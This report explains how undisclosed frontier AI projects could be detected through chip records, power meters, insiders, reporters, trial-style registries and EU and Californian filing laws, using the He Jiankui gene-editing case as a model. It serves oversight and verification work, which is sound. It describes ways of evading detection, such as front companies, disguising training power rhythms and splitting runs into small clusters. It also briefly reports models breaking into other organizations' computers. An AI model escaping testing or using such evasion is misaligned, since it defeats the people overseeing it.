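# Detecting Undisclosed Frontier AI Projects: Registries, Filings, Records, Insiders and Reporters

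## What an undisclosed AI project is and what traces it leaves

An undisclosed AI project is the training or use of an AI model that its operator has hidden from the public or from an authority entitled to know. Scientists and companies in other fields have hidden work that broke the rules, and some were found out through a public register, a purchase record, an insider or a reporter. If someone trained or used one of the most capable AI models in secret, who would notice, and when?

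A software company with a new model on its own servers leaves quite different traces than an army with an unmarked data center. A tripwire is any record, person or observation that reveals a hidden project without the consent of those running it. A detection channel is a route to such a discovery, such as purchase records or insiders, and the detection lag is the time from the project's start to its exposure.

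### Training runs, chips and operations

Developers make a large model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the standard rises as models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as its first model above an estimated 10²⁶ FLOP. It extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These counts cover only publicly announced models, so they omit secret ones.

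Chips differ in speed, and analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and counts a server with eight of the newer B200 chips as about 18 H100-equivalents. From there the size of a run is plain multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × rated operations per second × seconds × share of the rated speed achieved

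*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites 54 days of Llama 3's training, which Meta ran on 16,384 H100s. At full rated speed, those chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, but the true figure was lower because real runs fall well short of full speed. Parshall estimates that completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s even if the chips never stopped. They would draw 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 homes.

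Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, with or without a public release. Some of it is routine. OpenAI finished the main phase of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*.

### Four kinds of undisclosed project

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared computing into accounting for activity in known data centers and making sure that no hidden ones exist. Kinds (a) and (b) below belong to the first task, and (c) and (d) belong mostly to the second.

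**(a) A known company uses an unannounced model internally.** Claude Mythos Preview is a case with unusually exact dates. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on February 24, 2026. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed the model's existence from a draft blog post that the company had left in an unsecured data store. Anthropic published a system card, the technical report on the model, on April 7. The model's existence thus became public 30 days after its first internal use and longer after the start of training, though outsiders do not know how much longer.

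**(b) A company trains above a legal threshold on rented computers and does not report it.** The building and chips are known, and the cloud company that owns the chips sends a bill every month. The company training the model hides the purpose of the computation or its total size.

**(c) A group runs a private cluster of about 10,000 smuggled or untraced chips.** Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. Parshall assumes another 60 percent for cooling, which brings the total to 16 MW. By his arithmetic, such a group could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months but would need four years to reach 10²⁷.

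**(d) A state runs a project with 100,000 chips or more.** Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW. A cluster of that size would take five months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. An open national project could be far larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers one with 27 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Nobody could hide that much hardware, so a secret project would be limited to a small fraction of it.

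There may be enough untraced chips for projects of kinds (c) and (d). Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owning company. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips if the United States and China both enforced the search. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million would still be about 300,000 chips, enough for three projects of kind (d) or thirty of kind (c) if one operator could gather them in one place.

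### Illegal, or merely undisclosed

The four kinds differ greatly in legal status, which affects detection because officials can usually demand records or open an investigation only when a rule covers the activity.

A company may meet every duty it owes to an authority and still keep a model of kind (a) from the public. OpenAI (2026) names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as legal requirements for its safety practices. Both deal with how a developer manages and reports risk, but neither requires it to tell the public about every model it uses in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, suggested that companies be open about their internal systems in return for access to energy and government help with security.

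In kind (b), the training may be lawful, and the offense is the failure to report it. Kind (c) usually involves a crime somewhere in the supply chain. The United States bars the export of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China without a license. That rule is at issue in Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), and Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025. But untraced chips are not always smuggled, since a group that buys them second-hand in a country without controls may own them legally. A draft treaty that Parshall uses as his benchmark would close this gap by requiring registration of clusters above roughly 16 H100-equivalents, but it is still a proposal. In kind (d), a government can make its own secrecy lawful, but it may break another country's export rules to get the chips. That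 is often the only offense a foreign investigator can pursue.

### What each stage leaves behind

| Stage | Trace | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Invoices, customs declarations, serial numbers, loans secured on hardware | Manufacturers, resellers, customs offices, banks |
| Building or renting a site | Building and turbine permits, leases, visible cooling equipment | Local authorities, landlords, cloud companies, satellite operators |
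| Drawing power | Grid connection requests, meter readings, water use | Utilities and their regulators |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, departures from other employers | Job boards, recruiters, the staff themselves |
| Training | Hours of chip use, a regular rhythm in the power draw | Cloud companies, site owners, engineers |
| Using the model | Internal documents, early customers, unexplained effects outside | Employees, customers, whoever feels the effects |

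Evidence from the chip stage emerged in November 2026. A company at a Shanghai data center had pledged a rack of banned Nvidia chips as security for a loan of about $14 million, and the loan filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's reporters looked the number up in a public warranty database and traced the rack to its manufacturer (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*), Gigabyte Technology (Bonifacic 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). This is strong evidence, but of only a small amount of computing power. One such rack holds 72 chips, perhaps 160 H100-equivalents or somewhat more, and nobody can tell from its serial number what it was used to compute.

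Construction is harder to hide, at least for a big site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers estimate a data center's capacity by combining land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and aerial images of cooling equipment. Kinds (a) and (b) skip this stage because they use existing buildings. These traces are also slowly shrinking. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, so the power needed for a given run halves in about a year and a half. They conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than buildings.

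Hiring leaves the least revealing records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal to link scattered public records into one network, lists job boards among its sources, but an advertisement for a data center technician looks the same whether or not the employer is hiding a project. The people hired matter more, because each new engineer could disclose the project. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs fewer engineers than one of 100,000.

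Once training starts, the chips tend to compute in step and then exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls with each round. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that this rhythm can be detected at the meter of a whole facility. An operator can blur it, but in small-scale tests the only disguise that defeated the detector required 93 to 267 percent more computation for the same result. This is a real obstacle for kind (c) if someone has a meter on the site. Metering does little to expose kind (a), because everyone already assumes that a leading AI company is training something, and the rhythm does not identify the model.

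Use of the finished model leaves traces mainly in what people know. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources for its account of unreleased systems at the two companies. A reporter would find far fewer sources at a secret state laboratory.

An operator might hide any one of these traces. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, a 2024 student project, Cankaya argued that hiding several at once is much harder, so detection is feasible for large sites. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it. It also assumes that the traces are separate, and often they are not. If one front company signs for the chips, the lease and the electricity, all three records lead only to that company and not to the operator.

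### Four questions for every channel

A detection channel can be judged by whether it depends on the wrongdoer's cooperation, whether it produces a signal before or after the harm, who has to monitor it, and how often it is wrong.

Sources of evidence differ in how much cooperation they need. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation group METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which chose to give it access. Nobody of kind (c) or (d) would do the same. Satellite images need no one's permission, while meter data need a willing utility, and Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by how much cooperation they require. The Shanghai loan falls in between. The borrower supplied the serial number itself because it wanted the money and the bank wanted security. Such records are valuable to investigators because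 people have their own reasons to fill them in correctly.

On timing, Parshall offers a way to work out how long a watcher has. The longest training run worth starting lasts

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. Anyone who plans a longer run loses to a rival who starts later with better equipment. With growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent, figures meant for a world under a strict treaty, the sum of the logarithms is about 0.49 a year and T is about 740 days. With today's rates for the first two terms, 1.37-fold and threefold, T drops below nine months even before spending enters the sum. Actual runs can be shorter still, and an inspector who calls once a year could miss 54 days of training completely.

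With kind (a), use inside the company may cause harm before any release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new type of failure that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Anyone relying on this account, published on July 20, learned of the failures only after the episode was over.

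Most traces reveal a project only when somebody examines them. Close to 3,000 unpublished files were publicly accessible in Anthropic's data store, and they exposed the model only because two security researchers and a reporter read them. Utilities likewise hold meter readings for every customer. Parshall recounts that Sacramento's municipal utility once searched its readings for customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave the lists to police. A site of kind (c) draws thousands of times as much, but a utility that isn't looking for AI projects will see it as just another large customer.

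A channel that catches every hidden project may still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. The facility-meter test detects a periodic schedule, so other machinery with a similar cycle also triggers it. Parshall's search for small clusters of 16 chips, into which a developer might divide a larger run, shows how uncertain the number of false alarms can be. He would flag buildings that draw power almost evenly around the clock. In a sample of real meters, 6 of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts did so; in a model of the whole US building stock, about 8 of 492,000 did. The search would flag some 3,700 buildings nationwide at the rate from the real meters, nearly all of them false alarms, but only about eight at the model's rate, which inspectors could visit in a week.

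## Trial registries and the discovery of the gene-edited babies

A clinical trial registry is a public database where researchers describe their experiments on people. In November 2018 a reporter found an entry in China's registry and learned from it that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was trying to create the first gene-edited babies. The registry exposed this forbidden project only because He Jiankui had filed the entry himself, and by then the babies were probably a few weeks old.

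### Why researchers register trials

Researchers and drug companies tend to publish the trials that go well and leave the rest unpublished, so doctors who rely on journals get too favorable a view of the treatments. If every trial is registered at the start, others can notice when its results never appear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still gives this reason for registering trials, according to Pharmacally's *FDA Shines a Floodlight on Hidden Trial Data*.

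In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommended that journals publish a clinical study only if its researchers had registered it. Scientists need papers for their careers, so they had a reason to register even where no law required it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the American duty to register certain trials and submit their results comes from a 2007 act of Congress and a detailed 2016 rule. Since 2009, India has required registration before the first participant enrolls.

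The World Health Organization (WHO) gathers the records of national and regional trial registries on one search platform and sets a standard list of 24 items for each entry. The items include who may take part, how many participants the researchers want, what they will measure and whether they are still recruiting. According to Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*, the title of He Jiankui's entry described an evaluation of gene editing in human embryos, and the entry's dates ran from March 7, 2017 to March 7, 2019. The entry listed his university and a Shenzhen hospital as the organizers and the university as the source of funds.

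### The experiment and its exposure

On March 7, 2017, He Jiankui (He is the surname) applied to the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital for ethics approval. He planned to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos from fertility treatment to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The change might make the children resistant to the virus, and they could pass it on to their own children. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* reports that the application had seven signatures. The hospital later said that its ethics committee had never met to discuss the application and that it suspected forgery. Yet the head of its ethics panel had told the Associated Press (AP), "We think this is ethical," according to the AP story reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019).

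On June 10, 2017, two couples came to a conference room at the Southern University of Science and Technology. Both husbands had HIV, which they controlled with drugs. He Jiankui and a junior colleague took the couples through the consent forms, which called the project "AIDS vaccine development", and both couples agreed. Six more couples joined later.

His interest in the subject was public. At a conference in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, that summer, he presented experiments on mice, monkeys and more than 300 human embryos. He urged the audience to go slowly because a single failure could kill the field. The talk is on YouTube. According to Science, he did not mention that he had already begun the trial.

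A first attempt to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo failed. In April 2018 He Jiankui told several associates that a woman was pregnant. She gave birth to twin girls in October, though Caixin and the AP's first story put the birth in November. On November 8 a description of the trial appeared in the Chinese registry.

On November 25, Antonio Regalado, a reporter who covers biotechnology, published what he had found in the trial registry in MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). The documents showed that the team was recruiting couples and planned to transfer edited embryos into women's wombs. They also listed genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. Regalado could not tell whether any child had been born, and He Jiankui declined to comment when Regalado phoned him. Within hours, the AP answered that question by releasing a story it had already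 been working on.

Three days later, He Jiankui presented his data at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong and disclosed a second pregnancy. The next day, China's government ordered his team to stop work. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison and gave two colleagues lesser sentences, according to the press summary in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*.

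| Event | Date | Time left until exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics application | March 7, 2017 | 628 days |
| First consent meeting | June 10, 2017 | 533 days (about 17 months) |
| Confidants learn of the pregnancy | April 2018 | 7 to 8 months |
| Birth of the twins | October 2018 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Registry entry | November 8, 2018 | 17 days |
| Exposure in the press | November 25, 2018 | 0 |

Detection took 533 days, counting from the first consent meeting. Almost all of that delay came from He Jiankui's choice of when to file, because there was no entry to find for the first 516 days. Once the entry appeared, a reporter needed at most 17 days to find it.

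The registry entry also brought the news forward by perhaps only two months, or somewhat more if the journal had been slow to publish. Ryan Ferrell, a publicist whom He Jiankui had hired, told Science that they had planned to announce the births a month or two after the summit, together with a journal paper. The earlier disclosure may still have mattered, because He Jiankui had been discussing a joint clinic in China with John Zhang, the head of a New York fertility center, and Zhang dropped the idea after the scandal.

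### Why he filed at all

He Jiankui wanted to publish in *Nature*. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) explains that the journal requires authors to register any clinical trial before they submit a manuscript. He posted his registry entry on November 8, apparently without telling his own publicist, and had submitted the paper by about November 19. Without that requirement, he had little reason to put anything in a public database.

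The Chinese registry required an entry before the first participant joined, and He Jiankui registered almost 17 months late. His entry still met *Nature*'s rule, which, as MIT Technology Review describes it, only required registration before submission. Three people told the magazine that the editors at first thought the manuscript worth sending out for review, so the late date alone had not led them to reject it. They cancelled the review on November 26, after his university said it knew nothing about the research.

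A stricter journal rule might not have exposed He Jiankui's experiment. By the autumn of 2018 it was too late for him to register before recruitment, so if the journal had required that, he would have had nothing to gain from filing. Such a rule may deter someone who is still deciding whether to start, but it gives someone who has already started in secret a reason never to register. One compromise is to accept late entries and label them clearly as late.

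Caixin found that the registry's staff had told him on November 8 that the trial did not meet their requirements. By November 28 he had not answered their questions about the ethics review, the consent process, the research design and the funding. From November 30 the entry was marked "suspended or paused". The staff had spotted serious problems on the first day, but they raised them with the applicants, and Caixin mentions no warning to the health authorities. The public learned of the trial because the application was visible online despite being rejected, and Regalado read it.

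Parts of the entry may also have been false. It listed the university and the hospital as organizers, but both denied any involvement. The source of the funding is also unclear. Williams's *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded* reports on documents in which He Jiankui claimed government funding. He said at the summit that he had used his savings and his university startup funds, while provincial investigators concluded that he had raised the money on his own. An entry like this is good evidence that a project exists, because hardly anyone would invent a trial that could ruin them, but it is much weaker evidence of who funded or approved the work.

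The discovery also required someone who understood the documents. GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis* points out that a gene-editing trial would not ordinarily be news, because several were already under way in patients with cancer or rare genetic disorders. Those trials change cells in one patient, while this one changed embryos and therefore any later descendants. Regalado knew the difference, and before publishing he had Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist, check the documents.

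### The people who already knew

Ferrell has listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing before it became public. The exact number warrants some caution because Ferrell worked for He Jiankui, and a long list makhis former client look less like a lone rogue. But *Science* used interviews and emails to confirm that a number of these people, including some eminent scientists, knew or suspected.

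Stephen Quake, a Stanford bioengineer who had supervised He Jiankui, knew early about his idea of creating gene-edited babies and says he advised against it. When Quake heard of the pregnancy in April 2018, he wrote back, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, warned him that he was risking the child's health and asked to hear no more about it. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, had learned of the plan in August 2017 and looked for investors in a related business. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser, and the Chinese genome scientist Yu Jun sat in on the first consent meeting as witnesses. Deem told the AP that he had taken part in the work, while Yu says he was chatting and paid little attention. According to two unnamed sources, He Jiankui said he had also informed one of the organizers of the Hong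 Kong summit some months before it.

Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard early in 2018 that a hospital had approved He Jiankui's plan. Porteus spent more than half an hour telling He why it was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus says in the Associated Press's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). The trial had been running for at least seven months when they spoke. If Porteus had gone to a reporter or the Chinese health ministry that week, the trial would have been exposed before the twins' mother was known to be pregnant. A registry entry filed for a journal could not have exposed it that early.

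The AP also knew before the public. Easton, in *‘Aggressive but delicate’ reporting produces gene-editing exclusive*, describes a tip from a source, followed by three weeks of reporting. The work probably took longer, because AP photographs of He Jiankui in a Shenzhen laboratory are dated October 10, four weeks before the registry entry. The AP held the story under an arrangement with him, but the terms are not public. According to Science, the AP was to publish an exclusive at the same time as the journal paper, and He Jiankui "gave AP the green light" once Regalado's story was out. Easton says the AP waited because it refused to publish before outside experts had seen the data, and both explanations may be true.

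Marilynn Marchione, the AP's reporter, has declined to say where her tip came from. It may well have come from He Jiankui's own side, since an AP exclusive was part of the publicity plan. If so, the tip wasn't a tripwire, because he had consented to it. He did consent to the registry filing, but he did not expect anyone to read it so soon.

### How complete trial registries are

One case doesn't tell us how often a registry works. *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials*, an observational study, examined trials in He Jiankui's field. It combined a November 2020 search of WHO's records with the trials listed in two published reviews, and two reviewers independently extracted the data on 81 trials. Researchers had registered 67.9 percent of the trials in advance, but not the other 26. Medicine as a whole seems to do worse. The same article cites a 2018 study of 10,500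 randomized trials published in journals, which found that only 42 percent of the trials had been registered before they started.

Only 13 of the 81 entries gave the number or date of an ethics approval, and nearly a third had no information on the investigators. An outsider would often have had no basis for checking whether a trial was legitimate.

Both compliance rates cover only trials that researchers eventually registered or published. The genome-editing study included only trials with a registry number, and the 2018 study started from journal articles. A trial missing from both registries and journals, such as a herpes vaccine trial that reporters later uncovered, would not lower either rate. Someone searching for hidden projects needs to know how many such trials exist, and no study that starts from registries or journals can count them.

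Many of those people still don't report what they found. The United States requires results within a year of a trial's main completion date. In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6 percent of the trials that were very probably subject to this rule and past the deadline had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports that the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In an older analysis of 13,327 trials, which the genome-editing study cites, only 13 percent had reported within a year of completion. Some of the difference between the two figures arises because the FDA also counted results that arrived late.

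The FDA's count leaves out phase 1 trials, the first tests of a treatment in people, because the reporting requirement does not cover them. About half of the genome-editing trials were in phase 1. The American rule therefore does not cover the newest and least predictable experiments, and an AI rule that exempted research models would have a similar gap.

Researchers sometimes report harms less reliably than results. The first publicly known death in a gene therapy trial prompted the US National Institutes of Health to review the previous seven years of such trials. It found 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had promptly reported 39, or about 6 percent.

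### What happens to those who don't comply

The American penalties are serious on paper. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* lists a public notice of noncompliance, the loss of federal grants and a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding. Clinical Leader also mentions fines of up to $10,000 a day.

In practice, the FDA mostly sends letters. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that, as of spring 2026, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The reminders it sent in March 2026 alone covered more than 3,000 trials. An FDA spokesperson called them "targeted outreach designed to promote voluntary compliance," according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Two more companies received noncompliance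 letters in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

Fines are rare at best. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to publish its preliminary notices and start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion. European regulators have also been slow to act, but GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) describes a new enforcement drive by the European Medicines Agency, which campaigners found surprisingly swift.

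Outsiders do part of the monitoring instead. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so a group at Oxford University runs the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is overdue. The site also ranks the sponsors and keeps a running total of the fines the government could have imposed. The group needs no permission because the registry's data are public, but it can only find a missing report for a trial that already has an entry.

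Compliance looks much better where a regulator controls something valuable. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires further studies. RAPS's *Study* reports that companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and published the vast majority of the results. This can't all be credited to the regulator, since a company with an approved drug also has money and usually good news to share. Still, the contrast with the 29.6 percent fits what happened in Shenzhen, where a man who had ignored the registry's rule for 17 months submitted an entry because he hoped to publish in *Nature*.

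### The registry that WHO built afterwards

WHO set up an expert committee on human genome editing in December 2018, which asked for a global registry at its first meeting the following March. The committee called any failure to register relevant work "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science". A pilot phase, approved in August 2019, covers clinical trials that edit either a patient's cells or embryos. A second phase is meant to add laboratory research on embryos, but WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry* still describes it as a future phase.

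According to WHO's question-and-answer page *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020), the registry is a search filter that looks through other registries' records for words such as "gene editing" and "CRISPR". Nobody can register a trial there. WHO acknowledges that the filter can return irrelevant trials and miss relevant ones. In the study of 81 trials, 13 (16 percent) turned up only in the published reviews, which gives an idea of how many the filter misses.

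The WHO registry's filter would probably have found He Jiankui's entry, because its title contained the words "gene editing", but no earlier than November 8, 2018, when he filed it. The WHO registry gives researchers no new reason to file. MIT Technology Review reports that a panel of experts proposed one in 2019, suggesting that journals refuse any gene-editing paper whose project was missing from the registry. If He had described the trial in his entry as vaccine development, as he did to the couples, a keyword search might have missed it altogether.

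Of the 81 trials, only He Jiankui's was on embryos. Later plans to edit embryos became public in other ways. Denis Rebrikov, a geneticist at a large state fertility clinic in Russia, wanted to edit embryos first to make them resistant to HIV and then to prevent a form of hereditary deafness. WHO's director-general responded to early reports of his plans, according to RAPS's *WHO Commends Russian Response to Proposed Heritable Human Genome Editing*. In 2025 two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, began researching embryo editing, and the public learned of them from their founders and the press. Neither had started a trial, so a trial registry had nothing to list. The second phase of WHO's registry would cover research at this earlier stage.

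### What could play the part of *Nature* for AI

If the Chinese registry had kept applications confidential until it approved them, Regalado would have found nothing, because the registry never approved He Jiankui's. If the entries had not been searchable, or if no reporter had understood the significance of an edited embryo, the page could have gone unread until He made his own announcement. Without *Nature*'s requirement, there would have been no page. An AI registry would need all of these conditions, and the hardest to supply is a reward that the developer cannot get without filing.

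The desire to publish is unlikely to lead AI companies to disclose a secret project. Some AI researchers care about papers as much as He Jiankui did, but their employers earn money from customers and can keep a method secret for as long as they like.

Making sales depend on registration is more promising for a company with an unannounced model, kind (a), or one that trains on rented computers without reporting it, kind (b). Governments, banks and hospitals could refuse to buy any model without a public entry that gave the start of training, the total FLOP and the date of first internal use. A company that wanted their business would then file, but the entry could come late. If Anthropic had filed one for Claude Mythos Preview on the day it published the system card, the entry would have appeared 42 days after staff began using the model and 12 days after the press had revealed its existence.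 A company that built a model purely for its own research would have no reason to file.

For a registry to give an earlier signal, registering must get the developer something it needs at the start, such as a large amount of rented computing power, a grid connection or a bank loan. The borrower in Shanghai disclosed a serial number to get its loan, and the primer on internal deployment proposed giving developers energy in exchange for openness. If cloud companies asked for a registry number and checked it before renting out a very large cluster, projects of kind (b) would appear in the registry before the training run instead of afterwards.

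A group with smuggled chips, kind (c), already has what it needs without filing anything, and a state, kind (d), can supply its own buildings and electricity. Neither needs to publish a paper or find customers. An empty registry is therefore no evidence that such projects don't exist.

Even in a complete AI registry, dangerous projects would be harder to recognize than in a medical one. He Jiankui's entry had "human embryo" in its title, and those words were enough for a specialist to see that something was wrong. The entry for a dangerous AI model could list the same chips, dates and number of operations as the entry for a harmless one. A reader would also need to know what the developer was training the model to do, and would have to rely on the developer's own description.

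## Reports that AI developers must file

The European Union and California require developers of the largest AI models to file reports, and New York will from January 1, 2027. None of these laws creates a public record of training runs that an outsider could search the way Regalado searched China's trial registry. Most of what the public can read is about models already on sale, while reports about unreleased models go to officials in confidence.

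| Filing | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | Open to the public? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after crossing the threshold or knowing it will happen | European Commission | Only a list of models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU incident report | Serious incident with such a model | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office | No | Same |
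| California release report | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Day of release | Anyone | Yes, on the company's website | $1 million per violation |
| California incident report | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No | Same |
| California internal-use summary | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No | Same |
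| New York disclosure statement (from 2027) | Developing or running a model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the state | Before starting, then every two years | Department of Financial Services | Only a list of developers | $1,000 a day |
| New York incident report (from 2027) | As in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's registration | Public AI service that could sway opinion | In practice, before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Only a list of services | Suspension of the service |
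| US framework of June 2026 | Planned release of a top model | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | No | None; voluntary |

### The European Union's early notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Under the official text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more because developers plan training runs this large. According to Recital 112 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will qualify.

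This filing is due earlier than any other about a particular model. By Parshall's figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so even a developer that waited until it had crossed the threshold would have to file within about a month of starting training. If training took several months, the Commission would learn of the model long before customers did.

The public would learn less. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a new model, and the Commission must protect trade secrets. A developer can also argue in its notice that its model is an exception.

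The Commission may classify a model without waiting for a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but it first has to learn that the model exists.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organizations' computers. The requests followed up on documents that the two companies had volunteered and that the AI Office had found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

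### Whether the research exemption covers testing

Those requests raised the legal question of whether the Act applies to unreleased models at all, which determines how much it can reveal about them. Lawyers disagree on the answer, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The argument for an exemption relies on two passages of the Act quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release from the Act's scope. On this reading, a model that escapes during testing is not yet legally a general-purpose model, so its developer has no incident to report, and a company that never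 sold the model would never have to notify anyone of it.

The opposing argument starts from the two-week notice. Developers must file once they know a model will cross the threshold, and according to recital 112, they should know this before training ends. Hardly any models are on the market by then, so if everything before release were exempt, the early notice would almost never apply. The Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks during development, as the compliance firm SAIG notes in its guide to the duties.

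Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions. One could argue that this exception covers an AI agent that reaches a stranger's server, because the agent has left the laboratory. This argument is weaker than the one from the notice, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is not such a trial.

The two sets of passages are consistent if the early notice applies to models that a developer intends to sell and the exemption applies to models it intends to keep. But that reading would let a company avoid the notice by saying it has no plans to release the model. Recital 97 also counts against that reading, because it exempts developers from the duties for some models used only internally but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals guide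 the reading of the articles but cannot override them, so recital 97 strengthens the case against the exemption without settling it. Euronews called the October cases the first test of the rules' limits, so developers have no earlier decision to guide them.

### California's public and confidential reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places the most duties on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within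 30 days.

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a model. The report must include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. The law does not require a developer to state when training began, how many operations it took or when employees first used the model, which are the facts that someone looking for undisclosed projects would most want.

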